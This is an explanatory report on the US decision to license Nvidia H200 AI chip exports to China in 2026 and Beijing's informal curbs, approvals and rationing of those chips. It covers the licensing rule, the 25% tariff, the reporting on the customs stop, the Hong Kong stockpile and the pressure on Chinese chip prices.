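# China's January 2026 curbs on Nvidia H200 purchases

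## The H200 and the US decision to sell it to China

The H200 is a chip that data centres use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The United States had tried for three years to keep such chips out of China, and Nvidia, the American company that designs the H200, could not in practice sell it there until December 2025. That month, President Donald Trump announced that the US would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% charge. US officials published the licensing rule on 13 January 2026. That same week, as Susanne Braun recounts in *H200 in China*, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told border officials not to let the chip in, and that the government had advised technology companies against buying it unless absolutely necessary.

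### Why the United States controls AI chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Building the model (training) and running it for users (inference) both consist mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers, and an AI chip does a huge number of these calculations at once.

A leading AI model needs far more computing power than one chip can provide, so developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and divide the work among them. In June 2025 the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 H100s (closely related to the H200), 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips, according to the think tank Institute for Progress in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the computing power used in a leading training run has grown by a factor of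 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. A country that cannot get the chips in bulk will struggle to keep up, and American export controls are designed to exploit that difficulty. US officials also worry about military use.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, imposed the first broad limits, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips that kept them just within the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those two chips, and the next month Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 that met the new limits.

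The second Trump administration then restricted the H20 as well. According to Caixin Global's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), US officials told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a special licence to sell the chip to China. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that deliveries would resume. BIS approved the sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The H200 deal used the same arrangement, but with a larger government share and a far better chip.

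### How much better the H200 is

The H200 and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Their memory is fairly similar, and they differ mainly in computing power. Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can move data to and from memory) of 4.8 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes and 4.0 terabytes a second.

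US regulators measure calculating power as total processing performance, or TPP. The official formula appears in the annex to a tariff proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Each step counts as two operations on a datasheet, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed there. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips calculate faster but less precisely with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher only because it uses them.

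At 8 bits, the H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second and the H20 performs 296 trillion:

- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Ratio: 15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

The 16-bit speeds produce the same totals. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 for the H200 instead of 1,979 because the larger number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The US formula counts only performance without sparsity. That is half the listed figure, according to a footnote on Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, which calculates at the same speed as the H200. The difference also explains why published comparisons disagree. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists the H200 as 13 times as fast as the H20, but it compares the H200's speed with sparsity to the H20's speed without it.

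| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

(The B200 speed and bandwidth are one-eighth of the Institute for Progress's figures for an eight-chip server.)

Training is usually limited by a chip's calculating speed, while inference is usually limited by its memory bandwidth. The H20 was therefore decent for running models but poor for training them, so permission to buy the H200 mattered most for training.

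The H200, a Hopper chip, is clearly weaker than chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, but the size of the gap depends on the measure used. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell in inference. The Institute for Progress found that this claim compared the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for Hopper. It estimated that the two offer similar performance per dollar on many inference jobs, and that Blackwell offers up to five times as much on the jobs that suit it best. For training, a Chinese lab using H200s could match an American Blackwell cluster at roughly 50% extra cost. These rough figures assume that developers continue to train at 8 bits or more. Blackwell chips can also calculate at 4 bits, which Hopper chips cannot, so the H200 would fall much further behind if 4-bit training became common.

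### The announcement and the rule

In November 2025 the administration decided against selling China a version of Blackwell. On 8 December Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. He wrote that he had informed the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who had responded "positively!", and that "$25% [sic] will be paid to the United States of America" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China*, 2025). He did not specify what the 25% would be a share of. Only "approved customers" would receive the chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

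The post did not change any regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security still reviewed H200 license applications under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for qualifying chips. Officials now judge each application on its merits and can still refuse one that meets every condition.

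To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, is under both limits, as is the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD. The B200 exceeds both. The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which appears to rule out another made-for-China design.

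For each product, the rule caps the total processing performance exported to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counting from the first commercial shipments there to the date of the application. If US customers had received a million units of a chip, China and Macau together could receive at most 500,000.

Applicants must also certify, with supporting data, that the exports will not delay any existing or new US order for any of their advanced chips, not only the model being exported. They must certify too that chip factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for US users. This is hard to promise when supply is tight, because Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, manufacturing and packaging capacity.

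Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that every shipment matches the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test a representative sample of its own choosing rather than every chip.

The conditions on buyers mostly concern who ends up using the chips:

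- The applicant must confirm that they are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes.
- The buyer must screen its customers, so that barred parties cannot get in through remote access, meaning that they rent the computing power without ever holding the chips.
- The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, or with parent companies there.
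- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- The applicant must describe the physical security at the receiving site.

Much of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises routine checks on the certifications, but the Congressional Research Service noted a few months earlier that the bureau has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

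### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, but the rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. An H200 for China therefore has to travel to the United States, go through the laboratory, and then travel back across the Pacific.

The detour also let the government collect its money. On 14 January, the day after BIS issued the rule, Trump signed the tariff proclamation that contains the TPP formula. It put a 25% duty on imports of chips within two narrow performance bands. The H200 falls within one of them, which covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. Imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, industry and public bodies are exempt, so the obvious target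 is chips bound for China. The White House also ruled out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim on goods they re-export. The duty on a batch of H200s with a customs value of $100 million is therefore $25 million, which Nvidia does not get back when the batch leaves for China. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, concluded that the two measures together amount to a 25% export fee.

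The government had good reason not to call the arrangement an export tax. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which underlies the licensing system, forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the arrangement could be challenged on both grounds. The paper also questions whether the tariff fits Section 232, the trade law Trump invoked, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. These chips would probably never enter the country if the new rule did not require it. Defenders can reply that the duty falls on imports, that it might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in America. The courts may never settle the matter, because the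 companies with the clearest standing to sue have little reason to do so. Nvidia, for example, could lose the licences as a result of winning.

### Chips that China had already turned away

H200 sales also depended on China's willingness to buy, and there was evidence that it was unwilling. In July 2025, as Washington was clearing the H20 for sale again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, raised security concerns about the chip. In August, Bloomberg reported that China was urging companies to avoid it.

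In September the regulator went further and told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel existing orders, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also be used for AI, to fall outside US restrictions. Several Chinese companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of them.

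The order's scope is less certain. The Financial Times, citing three people, first described it as covering "all" Nvidia AI chips and then dropped the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In December, *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, still said that China had banned its firms from buying any Nvidia products. The evidence is stronger for an order against one chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, on top of official pressure against the H20. Even so, Beijing had discouraged or blocked both the H20, which the US government had licensed, and the RTX Pro 6000D, which was built to need no licence.

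A US export licence lets Nvidia ship H200s to China without breaking US law, but it cannot oblige Chinese companies to buy them or Chinese customs to admit them. Within a day of the announcement, Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether any new sales would follow, because Beijing had told companies not to use US technology. Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China eleven weeks later, when David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

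## What Beijing told companies and customs in January 2026

Nvidia began January expecting large H200 sales in China. Reuters had reported in December that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips for 2026 at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, worth about $19 billion at that price. It planned to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February and take orders for new production from the second quarter, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Sets Sights on China Again as H200 Chip Shipments Near*. The sales required Beijing's approval, which had not yet come.

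Over the next four weeks, news organisations reported a pause, a likely opening, something close to a ban, and then a first batch of approvals. Nearly all of the reporting relied on anonymous sources.

### From a pause to a stop at the border

The Information, an American technology news site, published the first report on 7 January. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it reported that the Chinese government had asked some technology companies to pause plans to buy H200s. Officials were still deciding whether to let the chip in and on what terms, and they wanted to prevent a buying spree in the meantime. *Nvidia’s chips are back in China?* (Carroll, 2026) points out that The Information did not name the companies or establish how many had received the request. The Information also expected Beijing to require purchases of Chinese chips. *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions,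 limits purchases to special cases* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that officials were considering a quota that would require H200 buyers to also buy a set percentage of domestic chips.

A day later, Bloomberg published an apparently contradictory report. Its unnamed sources said China planned to approve some imports for selected commercial uses as soon as that quarter. According to the article, *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*, officials meant to exclude the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises, but would consider individual requests from these users. It was unclear how much "critical infrastructure" would cover, and this could matter a great deal to a company like Alibaba, which provides computing services to many state firms and agencies.

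The two reports can both be true, because a government that intends to let some buyers import some chips has good reason to stop all orders until it has settled the terms.

Reports from the following week are harder to reconcile with an imminent opening. On 13 January The Information, again citing two people, reported that officials had told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only under special circumstances, such as university research. Reuters, summarising the story, described a "deliberately vague" directive to buy the chips only when "necessary", with no explanation of the term. Officials planned further meetings to pass on the directive, according to Stocktwits' *China Will Reportedly Allow Import Of Nvidia H200 Chips*.

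Reuters published its own account on 14 January, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried. It contained two separate claims:

- Three people briefed on the matter said that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the H200 was not permitted to enter China.
- Two of those people and one other source said that officials had summoned technology companies to meetings on Tuesday 13 January and explicitly instructed them not to buy the chip unless necessary.

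One of the sources said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but added that this might change. Another said officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

On 15 January MLex, a news service that covers regulation, gave a slightly different account of the customs order. In its report, *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026), the notice went to server makers and technology companies, not customs agents. The authorities may well have told both. On 16 January the Financial Times added support for the reports of a customs order, citing two people who said customs officials had blocked shipments.

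Three news organisations reported the customs stop, which makes it one of the better-supported claims of the month. Their sources may overlap, though, because the people who know about such an order mostly work at the same few companies and suppliers. Reuters' three sources had been "briefed" on the instruction, so they may have heard about it second-hand. None of the outlets published the text of the instruction.

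### How an unwritten order works

Officials could do this without a published rule by calling companies in and telling them what to do, a common practice in China called "window guidance". BIS had just published its own licensing rule with numerical limits that anyone can check, while Chinese companies had only what their representatives heard in these meetings.

Such a company might want 50,000 H200s to train its next model. It cannot look up whether this counts as "necessary", so it has to ask officials and persuade them that Chinese chips would not do. The Financial Times had reported earlier that Beijing planned to make buyers justify their purchases this way. If officials refuse, the company has no written rule to cite in its defense. If it orders the chips without asking, it risks annoying regulators whose goodwill it needs in the rest of its business. A cautious company will probably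 buy less than officials would have allowed.

The vagueness also makes the policy easy to change. Officials can later interpret "necessary" more loosely without announcing a reversal, or more strictly if domestic chipmakers complain. According to The Decoder, the ambiguity is probably intentional because Beijing will want to adjust the policy as it sees how Chinese AI models progress.

Pressure on buyers can miss some shipments, however, because a company might already have chips on order or might get them through a distributor that never attended a meeting. A stop at the border catches those shipments too. With only a border stop, companies could keep ordering chips and then lobby for the release of those they had already bought.

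The arrangement also left Nvidia uncertain. Its executives indicated at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, that they had not spoken directly to Beijing about approval. Jensen Huang did not expect a formal announcement and planned to look for purchase orders instead. Carroll reports that he told reporters on 6 January, "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders."

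### What Chinese officials said in public

Chinese officials said very little. After The Information's first report of the pause, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China was committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths" and was willing to maintain dialogue and cooperation. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

On 15 January an AFP journalist asked the Foreign Ministry to respond to Trump's remarks about approving H200 sales and taking 25%. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that on chip exports and tariffs "China has made clear its position more than once". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026* (2026), the ministry's transcript, contains nothing more on the subject. The customs administration and the ministries for industry and economic planning had not replied to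 Reuters when it published its report.

Reuters' sources said the authorities had given no reasons and had not indicated whether the measure was a formal ban or a temporary one. Outsiders could therefore read it as protection for Chinese chipmakers, a stopgap, or leverage in talks with Washington.

Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones, which was probably the biggest gap for companies with money at stake. If the instructions covered only new orders, purchases of many of the reported 2 million chips could still go ahead. But the customs instruction, as Reuters described it, made no such distinction, so it would also block chips that had already been ordered.

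### The first approvals

On 23 January, Bloomberg reported that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) approval in principle to prepare H200 orders, and that the companies could now discuss details such as quantities. Beijing would encourage them to buy some domestic chips as a condition but had set no exact number, according to Advisor Perspectives' copy of the story, *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). Bloomberg noted that this ran counter to recent reports of blocked shipments.

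On 28 January, while Huang was visiting China, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200 chips. Reuters changed the story considerably as it updated it. An early version, Business Recorder's *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), cites two sources and gives the size only as "several hundred thousand" chips. A later version, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), cites three sources and names the buyers, but does not mention that the approvals came with conditions.

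The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* gives the fullest account. Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were queuing for later rounds. Beijing was attaching conditions to the approvals but had not yet decided what they would be. A fifth source said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning the approvals into purchase orders.

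Companies that did not yet know the conditions of the approval could not work out what the chips would really cost them, so they had little reason to place firm orders. The batch of 400,000 H200s was also only a fifth of the 2 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. At $27,000 a chip, it would cost about $10.8 billion.

According to MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026), published on 29 January, Beijing required a fixed 70:30 ratio between Nvidia's products and domestic chips. If officials counted by number of chips, a purchase of 400,000 H200s would oblige the buyers to take about 171,000 Chinese ones (400,000 × 30 ÷ 70). Counting by money or computing power would give a different number. Only MLex reported the ratio, a day after Reuters' sources had described the conditions as unsettled, so it may have been a proposal rather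 than a final rule. Like Reuters, MLex named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies approved and put the total at several hundred thousand chips.

Huang was more cautious, saying on the day of the Reuters story that Nvidia had received no purchase orders and that Beijing had not yet given the necessary approvals, according to *Nvidia’s China Strategy Faces Continued Regulatory Uncertainty* (2026). By the test he had proposed at CES, the Chinese market had not yet opened. His account fits the fifth source's, and together they suggest that officials had told buyers they could proceed but had not yet offered terms the buyers would accept.

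The US licence terms were also unsettled. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in early February that Washington was willing to let ByteDance buy the chip, but that Nvidia had not accepted the proposed licence conditions, including checks on customers to keep the chips from China's military. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relays the report. The lack of orders in late January therefore does not prove that Beijing was still blocking sales.

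The Foreign Ministry again gave no direct answer when AFP asked on 29 January whether it could confirm the approvals. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, referred the question to the "competent authorities", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026* (2026). Some later accounts are more certain than this evidence allows. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from a Berlin think tank that studies China, states as fact that some 400,000 chips were approved. The trade-policy database entry in Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026) is based on the press reports and uses the word "reportedly", but it lists the measure as in force from 28 January.

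### Orders, payment terms and idle suppliers

The 2 million chips may not all have been firm orders. Reuters' sources said companies had ordered them, but a person who spoke to Bloomberg said only that Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they were interested in ordering more than 200,000 chips each. The Financial Times' sources said Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders from China. If Huang was right in late January that no purchase orders had arrived, much of the 2 million must have been requests and expressions of interest. Both the 1 million and 2 million figures exceed the 700,000 chips in stock, but nobody outside Nvidia could tell how much of the demand was firm.

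On 8 January, Reuters reported in *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*, citing two people, that Nvidia was demanding full payment upfront for H200s and that buyers could not cancel, get a refund or change the configuration afterwards. In special cases, Reuters said, they could offer commercial insurance or assets as collateral instead of cash. Nvidia had previously let some Chinese customers pay only a deposit. Under the reported terms, a company that ordered 200,000 chips would pay $5.4 billion upfront and bear the loss if Beijing then refused to let the chips in.

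On 13 January, an Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company required upfront payment and said it "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). The same day, The Information reported that some Chinese server manufacturers had already placed non-refundable orders, which Nvidia also disputed. The accounts conflict on who would carry the risk of a Chinese refusal. Some buyers may have been describing terms set by a distributor or server maker rather than by Nvidia, but no one has published a contract that would settle the question.

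Nvidia's suppliers were also exposed. Huang had said at CES that the company had "fired up our supply chain" for the H200, and the Financial Times reported that suppliers had been working around the clock for deliveries planned for as early as March. Two people told the newspaper that makers of parts such as the printed circuit board paused production after the customs stop (Report, *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*, 2026). If it is right, the suppliers took the order seriously enough to stop work within days, but a pause is easy to reverse and does not show that they expected a lasting ban.

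Buyers who could not wait could turn to the black market. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, citing the South China Morning Post, gives a price of around $330,000 for a smuggled server with eight H200s, about 50% above Nvidia's list price for China. That implies a list price of about $220,000, close to the $216,000 that eight chips would cost at Reuters' figure of $27,000 each. Tighter customs checks had also made the black-market supply unreliable.

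### What the share prices can show

Press coverage often treated Nvidia's share price as a verdict on the news from China. The moves on the main days were these:

| Date | H200 news | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | The Information reports a pause in orders | Up about 1% |
| 8 January | Bloomberg reports that China plans to approve some imports | Down 2.2%, to $185.04 |
| 14 January | Reuters reports the customs stop | Down 1.44%, to $183.14 |
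| 23 January | Bloomberg reports approval in principle | Up as much as 2.6%, then 1.5% |

In the first two moves, Nvidia's shares rose on bad news from China and fell on good news, probably because of other events. CES was on that week, and Nvidia had just presented its next generation of chips and told investors that it would beat its forecast of $500 billion in data-centre revenue by the end of 2026. Fintool's *Nvidia Demands 100% Upfront Payment for H200 Chips to China* (2026) records the fall on 8 January, the day of Reuters' payment story.

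The fall on 14 January, reported in Ad Hoc News' *China’s Import Ban Casts Uncertainty Over Nvidia’s AI Chip Ambitions* (2026), is at least in the expected direction. But Trump signed the 25% chip tariff that day, hours after a congressional hearing on AI competition with China, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. A daily closing price cannot show how much of the drop came from the customs report, the tariff or a general fall in technology shares.

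The rise in Nvidia's shares on 23 January is somewhat better evidence, because it followed Bloomberg's story within hours. But by 11:30 in New York the gain had shrunk to 1.5%, according to Capital Brief's *China tells tech firms to prepare Nvidia H200 orders*. The shares often move that much without any particular news.

A proper test would measure the change in Nvidia's share price in the minutes around each report and subtract the movement of other chip companies' shares. Chinese chipmakers' shares could serve as a check, because a ban on the H200 should help those companies, but Huawei, the most important of them, is not listed. Even a clean measurement would be hard to interpret. Huang had already said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero, so investors may have expected very little revenue from China, in which case even a real and lasting ban would barely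 have moved the price.

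## How China rationed the H200, and why

The approvals for more than 400,000 H200s that Reuters reported in January led to no sales for months. In May, Reuters reported that the US had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the chip. The Financial Times put the limit at up to 100,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so the American licences may have covered as many as a million. But that same month Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the H200 had not yet earned the company any revenue in China. She added that Nvidia did not know whether China would let any of the chips in, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

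### A limited allowance for training

On 8 July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI start-up DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to tell officials how many it needed and why it could not use a Chinese chip. Officials had not settled the total, but it might come to fewer than 200,000, less than half of what Beijing had reportedly approved in January. They wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to give priority to Chinese chips for inference.

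The Information relied on two unnamed people. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that a separate source told the South China Morning Post the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s. The plan itself is therefore fairly well supported, although the figure of 200,000 comes from The Information.

By American standards, 200,000 H200s is not many. Measured by total processing performance, they equal about 88,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s (200,000 × 15,832 ÷ 36,000). The Straits Times reports that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. If those were B200s, China's entire allowance would provide about a fifth of one such site's processing performance.

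On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" shipments had taken place under the licences. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he called the quantity "trivial". His remarks covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

### The August deliveries and the Hong Kong stock

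The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. On 19 August, Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report, which cited two people, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. If the US had allowed each company 100,000, Beijing had let in about a tenth of that number. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, was approving each purchase separately.

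Beijing wanted most of the remaining chips to stay off the mainland, and regulators were directing buyers to Hong Kong. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), cites two people for that figure. One person said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. Three people said that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Two Chinese ministries, Nvidia and four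 of the Chinese companies did not respond to Reuters.

Eleven days later Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products in the quarter ended 25 October. She added, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports the same figure and halt. Both accounts come from a public earnings call, so they are much firmer evidence than the anonymous reports about deliveries.

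Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales to China. That exclusion alone would mean little, because in August Nvidia had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for a quarter that then brought in $2.4 billion of it. The new information in November was that shipments had stopped.

The lost business is small for Nvidia. The licensed sales to China made up about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

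### Do the numbers fit together?

Kress gave the value of the sales but not the number of chips. Dividing the revenue by the price of about $27,000 that Reuters had reported before the sales began gives a rough estimate:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

Nvidia also shipped some H200s to China in the previous quarter, which ended on 26 July. They brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). At this price, that is fewer than 33,000 chips, which brings the total for the two quarters to at most about 122,000.

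| | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, reported in August | about 20,000 | $0.54 billion |
| Nvidia's sales, quarter to 26 July | under 33,000 | under $0.89 billion |
| Nvidia's sales, quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Possible total under the July plan | under 200,000 | under $5.4 billion |
| Stock in Hong Kong, reported in November | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

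The sales are somewhat larger than the deliveries. Reuters' source did not say how many companies "several" meant. If it was four to six, they received 40,000 to 60,000 chips, while Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter alone implies 89,000. There are a few ways to account for the difference:

- **Chips that Chinese companies bought but did not import.** A seller normally records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods, which can happen before they clear Chinese customs. A Chinese company could have bought H200s and left them in Hong Kong, as regulators were encouraging buyers to do.
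- **A higher price.** If Nvidia added the 25% US duty to a base price of $27,000, each chip would cost $33,750, and $2.4 billion would buy only about 71,000.
- **Other products.** Kress's figure covers all licensed Hopper data-centre products. It may include other Hopper chips, or equipment that Nvidia sold along with the H200s.

The Hong Kong stock of 600,000 H200s is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $27,000 a chip, licensed sales to China in the two quarters could account for at most about 120,000 of them, even if every chip sold was still in Hong Kong. A lower price does not explain the difference, because Nvidia would have had to sell the chips for about $5,500 each.

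Most of the stock was therefore probably unsold. Nvidia or its partners may have moved the chips to Hong Kong hoping that Beijing would allow them in. Alternatively, server makers outside China may have bought many of them, and Nvidia may not have counted those purchases as sales to China.

Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the start of the year. Subtracting sales of 89,000 to 122,000 leaves 578,000 to 611,000, which roughly matches the Financial Times's August figure of around 500,000. The match may be a coincidence, though, because nobody outside Nvidia knows how many more H200s it made during the year.

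There are also reasons to be cautious about the 600,000 figure. Kessler said in mid-July that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so if the figure is right, nearly all of the stock must have arrived in less than four months. If the chips went through the United States, as the licensing rule requires, the 25% duty would have come to about $4 billion at a customs value of $27,000 each, which is a lot to pay on chips without buyers. Nvidia may have expected Beijing to open the market, or the customs value may have been much lower, but two anonymous sources are thin support for such a large shipment.

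### What rationing cost Chinese companies

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is about $860,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, compared with a reported black-market price of around $330,000 in January.

This asking price came from a single source and may not be typical. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university tender on 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000. The server price works out at 750,000 yuan per chip, but that includes the server's processors, memory and networking equipment. Even the tender price is more than twice the $27,000 Nvidia was reportedly charging.

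For a start-up that needs 1,000 H200s, or 125 servers, the rise in server prices increases the bill from 250 million yuan to 750 million, and it might not find that many at any price. The shortage probably hurt smaller companies more, because ByteDance and Tencent could get at least some chips through the official channel. Servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, were an even more expensive alternative, on offer for more than 20 million yuan each.

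### How far Chinese chips could fill the gap

The H200's price probably would not have tripled if Chinese chips were a good substitute, though a worldwide memory shortage may explain part of the rise. Reuters reported that the H200 had capabilities Chinese alternatives had yet to match and was especially useful for training in combination with Nvidia's software. Developers who have built their training code around that software have to adapt and retest it before they can switch to a Chinese chip.

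The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November the research group Epoch AI estimated that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). China has plenty of electricity, so the main obstacle is chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, but it suggests that Chinese companies would struggle to build a cluster of the largest size from domestic chips.

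Huawei cannot easily raise its output because American export controls cover advanced chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips. They also cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A Chinese factory that makes more processors will not produce more usable AI chips unless it can also get more of this memory.

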